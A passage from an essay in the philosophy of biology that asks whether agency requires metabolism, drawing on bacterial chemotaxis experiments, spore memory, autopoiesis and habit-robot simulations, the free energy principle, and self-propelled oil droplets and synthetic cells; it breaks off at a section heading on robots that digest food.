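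### How a bacterium finds sugar

*Escherichia coli* swims in a fairly straight line, called a run, then tumbles for a moment and sets off in a new direction. Berg (1988) gives the average length of a run as about one second. Where the surroundings are the same everywhere, a run is equally likely to end at any moment, so the probability that it lasts longer than a time t is

P(run > t) = e^(−t/τ)

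where τ is the average length. When the bacterium is swimming up a gradient of sugar, it becomes less likely to tumble and its runs get longer. It never turns towards the sugar. It just postpones tumbling while conditions are improving, which is enough to carry it up the gradient. The mechanism, known as chemotaxis, has four main steps:

1. Receptors in the cell membrane bind the sugar or another attractant.
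2. This makes a protein called CheA less active, so it passes fewer phosphate groups to a second protein, CheY.
3. CheY with a phosphate attached makes the motors of the flagella turn clockwise, which causes a tumble. With less of it around, the motors keep turning counterclockwise and the run continues.
4. Over the next few seconds, an enzyme adds methyl groups to the receptors, which brings CheA back to its usual activity although the attractant is still there. Another enzyme removes them when the concentration falls.

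The last step, called adaptation, lets the cell respond to changes in concentration rather than to the concentration itself. The methyl groups serve as a short record of what the cell has recently encountered.

Metabolism supports every part of this process. It makes the proteins, supplies the phosphate and methyl groups, and maintains the proton-motive force, a difference in charge and acidity across the membrane. *Julius Adler* (2025), a National Academy of Sciences memoir by Adler's former student Gerald Hazelbauer, recounts that in 1974 the American biochemist and his colleagues identified this force as the motors' source of power. But metabolism can support the process in all these ways without determining which way the cell goes.

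### Swimming towards useless sugar

In the 1960s many biologists thought that bacteria found food by sensing the energy they got from it. Adler tested this idea in a 1969 article, which Lecuit reproduces in *Cellular Motility*. He put a thin glass tube containing a chemical into a drop of liquid full of *E. coli*. After an hour at 30°C he washed the outside of the tube, spread its contents on a plate and counted the colonies that grew the next day. Glucose attracted the bacteria at concentrations as low as about 0.4 micromolar.

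Some chemicals that *E. coli* can live on, including glycerol, did not attract it. The cells also did not swim towards pyruvate, although they readily oxidised it. *E. coli* turns the amino acid serine into pyruvate, and it swam strongly towards serine. If it had been sensing a product of serine or the energy released from serine, pyruvate should have attracted it too.

Adler also used mutants that lacked three enzymes needed to metabolise the sugar galactose. They still swam strongly towards it, as did a strain in which the genes for all three enzymes were deleted. Ordinary bacteria swam towards chemicals that resembled their usual attractants but that they could barely metabolise. Adler concluded that *E. coli* detects the attractants themselves, using at least five kinds of receptor.

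Two years earlier, he, John Armstrong and Margaret Dahl had found the reverse. They isolated 40 mutants that swam well but did not follow gradients. One of them grew at the normal rate and consumed serine, yet swam at random.

| Bacterium and chemical | Can metabolise it | Swims towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary *E. coli*, serine | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary *E. coli*, pyruvate | Yes | No |
| Mutant without the three enzymes, galactose | No | Yes |
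| Mutant that ignores gradients, serine | Yes | No |

These results support what *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* calls the metabolism-independent view, in which metabolism produces the machinery of behaviour but its current state does not influence what the cell does. They do not show that behaviour can occur without metabolism, because the galactose mutants were still metabolising other nutrients.

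The galactose mutants pose a problem for the theory of bio-agency. A defender can say that such a bacterium fails by its own standard, because swimming towards galactose does nothing to maintain it. That seems right, but nothing in the cell detects the failure. Natural selection matched the receptors to chemicals that were useful to the mutant's ancestors, much as an engineer matches a robot's sensors to a task. A defender can also reply that the bacterium makes its own receptors. This is true, but it concerns how the bacterium came to have the behaviour, which still does not depend on whether the sugar is useful.

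Metabolism can also guide bacteria indirectly, by changing their surroundings. In 1966 Adler placed *E. coli* in the middle of a plate of soft agar that contained food. The cells used up the food near them, which created a gradient that they followed outwards in an expanding ring. Their receptors detected only the chemical, but the gradient would not have formed if the cells had not been eating.

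### Steering by energy

Many bacteria respond to their own energy level, a behaviour called energy taxis. When their energy falls, they swim to a place that restores it. Taylor, Zhulin and Johnson (1999), in *Aerotaxis and Other Energy-Sensing Behavior in Bacteria*, say that energy taxis is widespread among swimming bacteria and is the only known behavioural response in some species.

*E. coli* can also steer by its own energy levels. In *Glycerol elicits energy taxis of Escherichia coli and Salmonella typhimurium*, Zhulin, Rowsell and colleagues (1997) found that both species swim towards glycerol at concentrations as low as one micromolar. The response required the cells to metabolise the glycerol, and it coincided with a rise in the voltage across their membranes. When the researchers supplied lactate, which kept the cells' energy production going without glycerol, adding glycerol neither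 raised the voltage nor attracted the bacteria. A receptor for glycerol itself should have responded in both conditions, so this is good evidence that the cells were following their energy levels.

This finding removes one of Adler's examples, but energy sensing still doesn't explain the behaviour of the galactose mutants. *E. coli* evidently steers both by detecting chemicals directly and by sensing changes in its own energy supply. *Characterization of CetA and CetB, a bipartite energy taxis system* describes two energy receptors in *E. coli*. Aer responds to changes in the chain of proteins that passes electrons from food to oxygen. Tsr responds to changes in the proton-motive force and is also the ordinary receptor for serine, so the two ways of steering share a receptor.

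In *Aer is a bidirectional redox sensor mediating negative chemotaxis to antibiotic-induced ROS*, Bhattarai, Moore and colleagues (2026) found that Aer also steers *E. coli* away from oxidising conditions, including those that some antibiotics create. *Salmonella Uses Energy Taxis to Benefit from Intestinal Inflammation* reports that an inflamed gut produces nitrate and tetrathionate, which *Salmonella* can use to respire without oxygen. Energy taxis helps the bacteria find these chemicals and makes them fitter in the inflamed intestine.

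Energy taxis is probably the best natural example of the adaptive agency that defenders of bio-agency describe, but Aer and Tsr monitor the cell's energy supply, not the condition of its body. They connect behaviour to metabolism in Boden's second sense, as a robot's battery gauge does. Low energy is more serious for a cell than for a robot, but that doesn't show that steering by energy requires a body that rebuilds itself.

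Simon Pollon's account of basic agency, in *Agency in the Natural World* (2019), puts less weight on what the receptors detect. Pollon argues that simple organisms are agents because they move towards the best overall place for them, given several needs that often compete. A bacterium could meet this condition by sensing chemicals, its own energy or both. The account still relies on biological needs, so anyone using it to decide whether a robot is an agent would first have to specify what the robot needs.

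### Spores that add up signals

When food runs out, the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* can become a spore, a partly dried cell inside a protective coat, which can survive for years. *Dry versus wet dormancy* describes the spore's core as glass-like, with so little water that reactions are suppressed, although the machinery for making proteins remains ready to restart. A dormant spore has no measurable metabolism.

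Kikuchi, Galera-Laporta and colleagues (2022), in *Electrochemical potential enables dormant spores to integrate environmental signals*, gave 2,244 dormant spores a three-minute pulse of the nutrient L-alanine. About 95 per cent stayed dormant. Two hours later the researchers gave a second, identical pulse, and about 52 per cent of the remaining spores germinated, so the first pulse had evidently changed the spores without making them germinate.

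The researchers proposed that the spores keep count using potassium. While a cell is becoming a spore, it builds up a high concentration of potassium ions inside. In their model, nutrients briefly open channels in the membrane and some of the potassium leaks out:

dK_i/dt = −F n⁴ [g_K(V − V_K) + g_n(V − V_n)]

Here K_i is the potassium concentration inside the spore, F is a constant, n is how far the channels are open, and V is the voltage across the membrane. g_K and g_n are the conductances of the potassium channels and of less selective channels, and V_K and V_n are the voltages at which the flow through each would stop. The spore germinates once K_i falls below a threshold. The leak requires no new energy because the ions flow down an existing gradient.

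Several experiments fitted the model:

- Mutant spores that started with less potassium were closer to the threshold, and 42 per cent germinated after the first pulse, compared with 5 per cent of ordinary spores. Extra potassium while the spores were forming removed the difference.
- Spores without a particular potassium channel also started with less potassium, and 30 per cent germinated after the first pulse. But later pulses did not make them more sensitive, as they did with ordinary spores.
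- Quinine, which blocks potassium channels, left about 80 per cent of ordinary spores dormant after the second pulse, compared with about 45 per cent without the drug.

Kikuchi and colleagues also used a fluorescent dye, thioflavin-T, to follow the spores' electrical state, which appeared to jump with each pulse. Li, He and colleagues (2023) cast doubt on this evidence in *Thioflavin-T does not report on electrochemical potential and memory*. They confirmed that spores remember earlier pulses, but found that spores without a protein coat also remembered, even though the dye barely stained them until germination was well under way. Li and colleagues suspect that the dye was sticking to proteins in the coat. They also note that the potassium model does not easily explain why the memory fades with time, and fades faster in warmth. Their criticism does not address the evidence from the mutants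 or the quinine, so potassium remains a plausible but not established explanation.

In *Early activation of bioenergetic metabolism powers bacterial spore germination*, Gupta, Caldbeck and colleagues (2025) measured light scattered from spores of a related species, *Bacillus megaterium*, after adding glucose. Electrons began to enter the respiratory chain after about 0.8 minutes, before the first detectable sign of germination at about 1.2 minutes. Biologists had thought that metabolism restarted much later, so this result leaves much less time in which a spore is waking but not metabolising. Potassium bromide, which the spores cannot metabolise, also made them germinate, so the trigger need not be food. Neither finding explains how a spore that stays dormant for two hours retains the effect of a pulse.

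### Norms and agency during dormancy

A spore that germinates in response to a passing trace of food may starve, and one that never germinates will never grow or reproduce. Adding up signals helps a spore germinate at a good time, so it is natural to say that this process can succeed or fail while the spore is still dormant. Yet a dormant spore is not maintaining itself. It lasts because its structure is stable, like the robot in the cupboard.

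A dormant spore's norms seem to depend on an organisation that the spore inherited from an active cell and can resume. A defender of bio-agency could say that the spore has no norms until it wakes, but then its memory of nutrients would have no function while that memory is forming, which is hard to believe. Basing norms on an inherited organisation keeps their link with metabolism but loosens it, because a system can then have norms while it is not rebuilding anything.

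On Barandiaran and Moreno's account, a dormant spore may have norms, but it is not acting on them, because it changes internally without doing anything to alter its interactions with its surroundings. They gave much the same reason for denying that *E. coli*'s switch to digesting lactose was agency.

Some animals survive similar interruptions. In 2021 Russian biologists reported reviving a rotifer, a microscopic animal, from Siberian permafrost about 24,000 years old, and it went on to reproduce. In 2015 Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco trained young roundworms to respond to a smell and then froze them. The worms still responded to the smell after thawing. A frozen worm does nothing, but its structure preserves what it learned. If we call it an agent while it is frozen, we must mean that it could act again, as we do when we call a sleeping person an agent. A switched-off robot could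 also act again, if it was an agent to begin with. A long interruption therefore does not distinguish the worm from the robot, although the thawed worm is still precarious and the robot is not.

### Which system is the agent

In the examples so far, the same cell both metabolises and acts. In larger organisms, the thing that metabolises and the thing that acts can be different. Fulda gives the example of neutrophils, white blood cells that chase bacteria much as an amoeba hunts its prey. A neutrophil has its own membrane and metabolism, but it catches bacteria to protect the body, not to feed itself. If metabolism determined whose norms a cell follows, the neutrophil should hunt for its own benefit.

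In 2015, Argyris Arnellos and Alvaro Moreno argued that a group of cells is an agent only if the processes that build the group and those by which it interacts with its surroundings depend closely on each other. An animal meets this condition because its cells together produce the movements that feed them all, but a loose colony may not meet it. This is a sensible account of why a cheetah is one agent and not trillions of agents, but it makes the organisation of the whole more important than the metabolism of each part.

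Microbes make the boundary less clear. An aphid cannot make some of the amino acids it needs and gets them from *Buchnera*, the bacterium that Barandiaran and Moreno considered alive but not an agent. The aphid walks and feeds, but part of the chemistry that builds its body takes place in the bacterium. Reynolds and Baedke (2025), in *From Autopoiesis to Symbiotic Entanglement*, argue that research on hosts and their microbes challenges the ideas of self-production and autonomy, and that theories built on these ideas should be less committed to them.

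A defender of the view that agency requires self-production can respond by counting the aphid and its bacteria as one agent, or by saying that an agent need only produce most of itself. The second reply is more natural, since only the aphid walks, but it makes self-production a matter of degree. A robot that made some of its own parts would then be somewhere on the same scale, and the defender would have to say how much self-production agency requires.

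### Behaviour without rebuilding

Biologists can break many of the links between metabolism and behaviour one at a time, but the link that matters most to the argument against robots is much harder to isolate. A bacterium stops swimming if an experimenter poisons its energy supply. This shows only that its motors need power, as a robot's do. To test the need for metabolism in the third sense, the experimenter would have to stop the cell from rebuilding itself without cutting off its energy.

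An antibiotic that blocks protein production nearly stops *E. coli* from rebuilding itself, but the cell can keep swimming towards attractants for some time using the proteins it already has. Suppose a treated cell behaves exactly like an untreated one for half an hour. If it is still an agent, then agency does not require a system to be rebuilding itself at the time, and anyone who holds that agency requires metabolism must appeal to how the cell came to exist or to what it would normally do. If it stopped being an agent when the drug took effect, then agency can disappear without any change in behaviour that an observer could detect.

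The experiment cannot show which of these descriptions is correct, because they differ on what makes a norm the cell's own. It also could not show that something else might replace metabolism, because metabolism made every protein the treated cell is using.

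## What computer models show about self-maintaining behaviour

Computer models can simulate metabolism and behaviour separately, whereas biologists can only study behaviour in organisms that metabolism built. A model can simulate a cell that only repairs its membrane, a cell that steers by its own chemistry, or a robot with self-sustaining habits but no chemistry. The habit models matter most to the argument about robots because they are the main attempt to identify what could replace metabolism.

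### A membrane that repairs itself

Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, published the first computer model of self-production along with their account of the concept. Particles of three kinds, called substrates, catalysts and links, drift about a square grid. Milan Zeleny developed the model in 1977, and Boden describes his version, which has about twenty rules. Together they work roughly as follows:

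1. A catalyst that meets two units of substrate turns them into one free link.
2. Free links bond into chains, but only at some distance from a catalyst.
3. A chain eventually closes on itself and forms a membrane. Substrate can pass through it, but the catalyst and free links inside cannot get out.
4. From time to time a link in the membrane disintegrates into two units of substrate and leaves a gap.
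5. The trapped catalyst goes on producing free links, and these can bond with the broken ends and close the gap.

The repair depends on a rule that stops free links from bonding near an existing chain. When Barry McMullin and Varela rebuilt the 1974 program in the 1990s, they found that the published description had left this rule out. Without it, the links inside the membrane join up with one another, and too few stay loose to fill the gaps.

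The membrane and the production of links depend on each other, much as a cell's membrane and its chemistry do. But the catalyst lasts because the programmers gave it no way to decay, and nothing in the model makes it. For this reason, some researchers deny that the simulated cell is autopoietic, as Shirt-Ediss (2016) notes in *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells*. The cell also seems to lack closure of constraints, since the catalyst channels the production of links and no other part replaces the catalyst.

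Maturana, Varela and Zeleny considered the simulated cell autopoietic but not alive. Maturana and Varela held that a living system has to produce itself in physical space, and a membrane on a grid encloses no physical space. They still thought people could make a living system by creating chemical conditions in which it would form itself, and that someone might already have done so without realising it.

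Randall Beer used a more abstract model, the Game of Life, which is a grid of squares that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (Beer, 2004) analyses a glider as an autopoietic system. A glider is a pattern of five lit squares that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. The pattern persists while its squares keep changing, but it does nothing to avoid other lit squares and usually breaks up when it runs into them.

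In 2025 Gautier Hamon and colleagues reported patterns that cope much better. They used Lenia, a relative of the Game of Life in which each point can take a range of values instead of just on or off. An automated search found rules under which a compact pattern travels, deforms when it hits an obstacle, recovers its shape and moves on. The experimenters chose the task, because their search favoured patterns that got past obstacles. But the pattern exists in the simulation only as long as it keeps re-forming, and nobody gave it separate sensors or motors.

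### A simulated cell that steers by its chemistry

In the original membrane models, the cell maintains itself without going anywhere. Shirt-Ediss describes a later version by Keisuke Suzuki and Takashi Ikegami, in which the membrane flows up a gradient like an amoeba. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, which Matthew Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo published in 2010, takes the membrane for granted and asks how metabolism alone could control movement. Its metabolism comes down to a single overall reaction:

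M + E + C → 2C + W

In the model, M is a supply of material, E a supply of energy, W waste, and C a catalyst that helps to make more of itself. C also breaks down steadily, so the cell loses it unless M and E keep coming in. Like *E. coli*, the cell either runs or tumbles, and its probability of tumbling is proportional to its concentration of C. Where food is plentiful, C builds up and the cell tumbles so often that it stays roughly where it is. Where food is scarce, C falls and the cell makes longer runs until it reaches a better place. Unlike *E. coli*, the cell does not compare present concentrations with past ones.

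In each experiment, Egbert and his colleagues spread 100 of these cells evenly over a square world and changed what was in it.

| What the world contained | What the cells did |
|---|---|
| One source of M and E | Gathered around it |
| The same source, with an alternative food everywhere | Mostly stayed where they were |
| Two foods in different corners, and later a chemical that blocked the use of one of them | Left the useless food and went on gathering at the other |
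| Food everywhere, and later a gradient of the blocking chemical | Moved away from the highest concentrations |
| A food that was usable only after a cell had absorbed another compound from a distant strip | Gathered at the food only if they had been through the strip |
| Crossed gradients of M and E, with a toxin | Gathered where the combination let their metabolism keep running |

The simulated cells left the food when a blocking chemical made it useless, although they had no receptor for either substance. A cell that approached the food because a fixed receptor detected it would have kept approaching, as Adler's mutant bacteria did with galactose, though Egbert and his colleagues did not simulate such a cell for comparison. They also imagine two compounds that are poisonous separately but nourishing together. A cell that steered by its metabolism would approach the mixture and move away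 from either compound alone, whereas a cell with receptors would need special machinery to do the same.

The advantage of steering by metabolism is therefore in dealing with unfamiliar situations. Natural selection could give a cell with receptors the right response to any one of these situations, but only after its ancestors had met it. *Behavioral metabolution*, a follow-up by Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, describes the link between metabolism and movement as an "intrinsic evaluation" of a new situation, made while the cell is in it. Steering by metabolism alone also has drawbacks. In *Bacterial chemotaxis*, Egbert (2013) found circumstances in which simple versions of both strategies failed to prolong a simulated cell's life, and showed that a simple switch could combine them.

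The cell's own chemistry determines what counts as food, which seems to be good support for bio-agency. But *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* weakens this support by conceding that the cell could find food even if C did not help make itself. A simpler reaction, in which food turns into a product that affects tumbling, would produce much of the same behaviour. The steering requires an internal quantity that rises when supplies are good and falls when they are bad, and a robot's battery charge is such a quantity.

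These cells also use no resources to move. A cell that had lost all its C could never make any more, yet it would keep swimming in a straight line until it reached the edge of the simulated space. Moreno and Etxeberria argued that a bacterium's activity and its existence are aspects of one process. In this model the two are separate, because the programmers wrote a rule for swimming that does not depend on the cell's survival.

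### Robots that recovered from inverted vision

If behaviour in a model doesn't require self-production, perhaps norms don't either. Engineers have found it difficult to make artificial agents that physically produce themselves, as Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) observe in *The Problem of Meaning*. They favour an alternative that Di Paolo proposed in 2003, to build robots with mechanisms "for acquiring a way of life, that is, with habits". The robot's body could be ordinary metal, but its patterns of perceiving and moving would sustain themselves, a property Kiverstein and colleagues call sensorimotor autonomy.

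Di Paolo had already simulated robots whose controllers reorganised themselves. People who wear goggles that invert what they see blunder about at first but can often move around normally after days or weeks. Ashby had suggested a general mechanism for such recoveries in the 1940s, when he built a machine called the homeostat. Whenever one of its variables left a set range, the machine changed its own connections until it found an arrangement that kept the variables in range.

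In 2000 Di Paolo applied this idea to a simulated robot with two wheels, two light sensors and a small network of artificial neurons. Each neuron had a range of normal activity. As long as it stayed in that range, its incoming connections did not change. Outside the range they changed according to rules of which the simplest was, in outline:

Δw_ij = η_ij p(z_j) z_i z_j

Here w_ij is the strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j, z_i and z_j are the neurons' activities, and η_ij is a rate of change specific to that connection. The function p is zero while neuron j is in its normal range. Di Paolo then used a genetic algorithm, which copies and varies the most successful controllers over many generations. A controller scored well if its neurons mostly stayed in range and the robot approached a series of lights.

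He then swapped the left and right sensors of the evolved robots, which made them turn away from lights instead of towards them. The swap also pushed neurons out of their normal range, so their connections began to change. After long enough, robots could approach lights again, although none of their ancestors had had swapped sensors.

This is impressive adaptation but a weak example of a robot with its own norms. Di Paolo chose the neurons' normal range and selected the robots for approaching lights. The rule for changing connections does not refer to lights. Swapped sensors disturb the neurons because evolution happened to produce networks that are stable when the robot approaches lights. A network could in principle become stable again while the robot sat in the dark, and this would count as full recovery by the standard of its own neurons.

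In *Behavioral Adaptive Autonomy*, Barandiaran nevertheless took the simulation as evidence that this kind of plasticity could make patterns of behaviour autonomous. The need to survive rarely determines exactly what an animal does, since many different routines would keep it alive. Di Paolo thought that habits determine the rest, and that they are the origin of intentionality. Testing that idea required a model in which a pattern of behaviour, rather than the activity of single neurons, maintained itself.

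### Habits that reinforce themselves

Egbert and Barandiaran built one in 2014. They treated every combination of sensor readings and motor settings as a point in an abstract space, so that a robot traces a path through this space as it acts. The controller has no goal and receives no reward. It makes the robot likelier to follow paths that it has followed before, in three steps:

1. If the robot enters a part of the space where the controller has few records, the controller creates a new one, called a node. The node stores the current state and how that state was changing.
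2. Each node has a weight, which rises when the robot is close to the stored state and otherwise falls.
3. The nodes near the robot's current state adjust its motors. They push it to continue as it did when they formed, and they pull it back towards the old path if it has strayed. Nodes with more weight have more influence.

The rule for a node's weight, w, is:

dw/dt = −1 + 10 d(p, x)

The variable d measures how close the robot's current state, x, is to a node's stored state, p. It equals 1 when the two are identical and drops almost to 0 a short distance away. The node therefore gains 9 units of weight per unit of time while the robot is exactly at the stored state, and loses 1 while the robot is far away. Its weight holds steady if d averages one tenth over time. A path keeps its influence if the robot repeats it often enough, and otherwise gradually loses influence to other paths.

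In some runs, Egbert and Barandiaran had a separate program drive the simulated robot for a while and then handed control to the nodes, and the robot kept repeating what it had been doing. Under suitable conditions, it could also settle into a repeating pattern without this training, and different surroundings produced different patterns. A habit in this model depends on the robot's body and surroundings as well as its controller, because the robot's movements change what it senses, and what it senses determines which nodes act next. The same nodes in a different body or room might not produce the habit.

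### Whether a habit can set a norm

The robot's body is unaffected when one of these habits lapses. Those who think agency requires metabolism will therefore say that the lapse is not a failure, just as a flat battery doesn't threaten a robot's existence. Defenders of sensorimotor autonomy reply that the habit itself ceases to exist. Kiverstein and colleagues give the example of smoking a cigarette in the morning. The neural, muscular and environmental processes behind the habit depend on the smoker repeating it regularly, and it will die out if she doesn't. The habit sustains itself even though it harms her body, so its norm cannot be the body's norm.

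This reply is not enough, because too many things sustain themselves in the same way. Walkers keep a footpath across a field clear of grass, and more people walk there because it is clear. If they stop, it grows over. The path is precarious and helps to cause the activity that maintains it, but nobody thinks it has failed when it disappears. Defenders of bio-agency met the same problem with candle flames and solved it by requiring adaptivity, and a habit should have to meet that requirement too.

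The 2014 robot probably doesn't meet this standard. Its nodes pull it back when it strays slightly, much as a flame recovers from a slight draught, but nothing in the controller detects that a habit is fading and acts to save it. A better candidate would have many habits that supported one another, and would revive a neglected habit before the others suffered. Kiverstein and colleagues describe something similar when they say that situations matter to an agent because they affect the stability and coherence of its whole repertoire.

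Another objection is that a habit's survival need not be good for anyone. The smoker may be glad to have lost her habit. But she can judge it by her body and her other plans, whereas a robot that consisted only of habits would have no other standard. If a critic asks for whom losing those habits would be bad, the only available answer is the network of habits. Defenders of bio-agency have to give a similar answer about bacteria, since a bacterium has nothing to lose except the organisation that keeps it going. Anyone who accepts this answer for a network of chemical reactions needs a reason to reject it for a network of habits.

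In *Behavioral Adaptive Autonomy*, which he wrote before the habit model, Barandiaran argued that behaviour inherits its norms from metabolism, because metabolic variables such as blood glucose signal whether the animal's current way of dealing with the world is working. On this view, a habit that does not serve a living body has no norm to inherit. Barandiaran also noted that research on habits need not address this relationship, and that giving a robot an energy budget would not be enough to make its behaviour autonomous.

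This is a plausible account of animals, but it assumes that behaviour can get its norms only from the underlying metabolism. The smoker's habit suggests otherwise, if it has a norm at all. Barandiaran himself later helped write both a definition of agency that does not require metabolism and the 2014 model.

Tomczyk, who thinks agency could arise from processes other than those of life, points out that Varela introduced autonomy as a generalisation of autopoiesis so that it could apply to non-biological systems. She says that an artefact's designers must leave it considerable room to produce and maintain itself for it to qualify. She mentions learning neural networks and communities of robots, whose behaviour becomes far more complex than the rules their programmers wrote, but she leaves open whether any of these systems is autonomous, and complexity alone would not make it so. She also observes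 that enactivists, the school to which Di Paolo and Barandiaran belong, usually assume that autopoiesis is a necessary condition when they discuss sensorimotor agents.

The proposal is therefore structurally sound, but no complete example of it exists. If precariousness and adaptive regulation are enough to give a cell norms, they should also be enough to give norms to a network of habits that had both. This is a serious problem for the premise that only metabolism can provide norms, but it is not yet a reason to call any existing robot an agent.

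### Free energy as a formal tool

A builder of such a robot would need a way to specify what it means for habits to support one another. Kiverstein and colleagues hope to find one in the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. The principle starts from the observation that an organism stays within a small set of the states it could be in. A fish is nearly always in water, and a person's body temperature is nearly always close to 37°C. A sensory state that is improbable for that kind of organism has high "surprise", in a technical sense that has nothing to do with feeling surprised. The organism cannot calculate surprise directly, but it can reduce a related quantity, free energy:

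F = −ln p(s) + D[q(x) ‖ p(x | s)]

The first term is the surprise of the sensory state s. In the second term, x represents the hidden causes of s, q(x) is the organism's implicit estimate of those causes, and D is the gap between that estimate and the correct one. D is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise. The organism can lower F by improving its estimate or by acting so that it senses something less surprising.

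The free energy principle applies to far too many systems to define agency. Two pendulums hung from the same beam come to swing in step, and a physicist can describe each as reducing its free energy by inferring the motion of the other. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference. They reserve "adaptive" active inference for systems that compare possible courses of action by the free energy they expect from each. Such systems favour actions that should produce the observations they prefer or reduce their uncertainty.

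They then sketch how a network of habits might fit the mathematics. One component enables another if its activity keeps the other's inputs within the range the other needs. If every component enables at least one other and is enabled by at least one other, the network sustains itself. They make this argument informally and leave building a model to future research. Nave objects that a modeller must already know how the system is organised to draw the statistical boundaries around its components. The sketch does not really answer her objection, since it starts with the components already marked off.

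Kiverstein and colleagues use the example of a simulated bacterium that Alexander Tschantz and colleagues published in 2020. It chose between running and tumbling by expected free energy, learned what tumbling did, and moved at least somewhat towards food. Kiverstein and colleagues say that it has a minimal form of sensorimotor agency. But its programmers specified which observations it preferred, and it has no habits that would die out if it stopped exercising them. The simulation shows that free energy can describe how a system regulates itself by a norm, but it doesn't show how the norm came to be the system's own.

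Two groups of critics think the mathematics of the free energy principle rules out agency. Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Beer argue that organisms change their whole range of possible behaviour as they develop and learn, whereas a system that keeps returning to the same set of states retains no trace of its history. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues analysed simple systems that satisfy the principle's assumptions and found that each system and its surroundings had to influence each other symmetrically. That would exclude interactional asymmetry, one of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's three conditions for agency.

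Kiverstein and colleagues answer that the models are idealisations, and that a real system can depart from their assumptions for a time while conforming to them on average. An exploring animal, for example, accepts more uncertainty now to have less later. This is a fair defence of using the models as approximations. But Kiverstein and colleagues also seem to allow that agency happens during these departures. If so, the equations describe an agent least accurately when it is acting.

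### Simulated bodies and real controllers

Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that a model of autonomy may not itself be autonomous. The simulated bacterium has no material body and exchanges no matter or energy. In 2019, Froese, one of these colleagues, and Shigeru Taguchi had argued that meaning can make no difference to an artificial agent in a fully deterministic world, because the equations already determine what it will do. They concluded that the agent's interactions with its surroundings must include some indeterminacy. This argument is less convincing than the point about bodies. If physics turned out to be deterministic, the argument would apply equally to bacteria, and adding random numbers to a robot's controller would not give the robot anything to care about.

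The lack of a body is a more serious problem for models of metabolism than for models of control, because a computer can run a working controller but can only imitate a working metabolism. Zeleny's membrane and the cells of 2010 do not really metabolise, for the reason Boden gave about the norns. But if an engineer copied the 2014 habit controller into a wheeled robot, the motors would really turn and the robot would repeat its old routes.

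Even then, the habits would not be precarious in the way a cell is. They fade because the program keeps subtracting from the weights of neglected nodes. If the engineer paused the program, the weights would stay the same, and the robot could later resume its habits. To get closer to the cell, an engineer would have to build the controller from physical connections that weakened by themselves unless the robot's own behaviour kept renewing them.

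## What droplets, robots and living machines show

An engineer can pause a program that simulates a cell, but not a droplet of oil reacting with the water around it. Chemists and engineers have built several physical systems with something like a metabolism, including droplets that carry their own fuel, robots that digest flies and small swimming machines made entirely of frog cells. Each has some of the features that occur together in a bacterium and lacks others, so these systems can help show which of those features the argument against robots depends on.

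### Oil droplets that move themselves

In 2007 Martin Hanczyc and colleagues put droplets of an oil, nitrobenzene, into alkaline water. The oil contained oleic anhydride, which served as fuel. Egbert (2021), in *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets*, explains how such a droplet moves:

1. At the droplet's surface, the fuel reacts with the water and splits into two soap-like molecules, which change the surface tension.
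2. If the reaction runs faster on one side, the tension becomes uneven and the surface flows to even it out.
3. The flowing surface drags on the surrounding water, which pushes the droplet along.

The droplet tends to move towards more alkaline water, where the reaction runs faster. Some researchers have called this a basic form of agency or cognition.

Egbert points out that the droplet itself is not preserving anything, because a drop of oil can sit in water without any supply of energy. The reaction, the flow and the movement do need a supply, and they help one another to continue. Egbert simulated a droplet to find out whether its movement prolongs this combination of processes. In his model, the fuel P reacts with an alkaline chemical H to make the soap-like product A:

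P + H → 2A

When the droplet carried a fixed load of P, as the real ones did, moving towards more H shortened the reaction, although swimming to better conditions might seem to protect it. A droplet that Egbert held still made the same amount of A over a longer time.

The result changed when the simulated droplet could absorb more P from the water. Egbert placed the highest concentrations of P and H in different spots and kept them constant. The droplet moved back and forth, then came to rest between the two. When he made P harder to absorb, it settled nearer to the source of P. It did this without a sensor, because the scarcer ingredient limits the reaction and the droplet moves towards the side where the reaction is fastest. When the concentrations could change, the droplet used up the ingredients around it and got stuck among places it had already emptied.

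Egbert considers this a simple form of adaptive self-preservation, and it goes further than anything a candle flame does. But the reaction at risk is also the only thing that steers the droplet, so the droplet lacks the partly independent regulation that Barandiaran and Moreno require. The refuelling droplet is also only a simulation, though real droplets have moved some way towards it. Stafford, in *Researchers have developed a new kind of self-propelling oil droplet*, reports that earlier kinds either consumed themselves or ran out of internal fuel, and that Tadashi Sugawara's team then made droplets that react with the surrounding solution. Hanczyc (2014), in *Droplets*, describes droplets that ran on an unpurified mixture based on hydrogen cyanide, of a kind that might have existed before life. These droplets could also follow chemical gradients, so the behaviour does not depend on a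 few carefully chosen pure chemicals.

*Acceleration of lipid reproduction by emergence of microscopic motion* links movement to a reaction that speeds itself up. An ingredient in oil combines with one in water to make a lipid. The lipid molecules gather into tiny clusters that help the two ingredients meet, so more lipid forms. The clusters also set microscopic droplets of octanol moving, and this motion speeds up lipid production. The octanol does not react with the ingredient in the water, so the droplets move but do not reproduce, whereas a bacterium does both.

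### Synthetic cells

Building a fully autonomous cell from non-living ingredients is much harder, and nobody had done it by mid-2026. One of the main obstacles, according to *Building a community to engineer synthetic cells and organelles from the bottom-up*, is connecting genetic information with a structure that reproduces. The cell must use its genetic instructions to build another cell and pass on a copy of them.

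Biologists have got further by starting with a living cell. In 2016 scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute reported a bacterium with only 473 genes. They had designed its genome, synthesised it chemically and put it into an existing cell. The bacteria grew and divided but could not swim. In 2022 Hana Kiyama, Makoto Miyata and colleagues added seven genes from a swimming species to a similar cell, and some of the cells began to swim.

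Kiyama and colleagues added genes for swimming to cells that already had a metabolism. Roboticists usually work in the other order, starting with movement and wondering how to add a metabolism. The new genes did not enable the cells to steer towards food. By Barandiaran and Moreno's standard, such a cell can metabolise and swim without being an agent, because its swimming does not respond to its needs.

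### Robots that digest food

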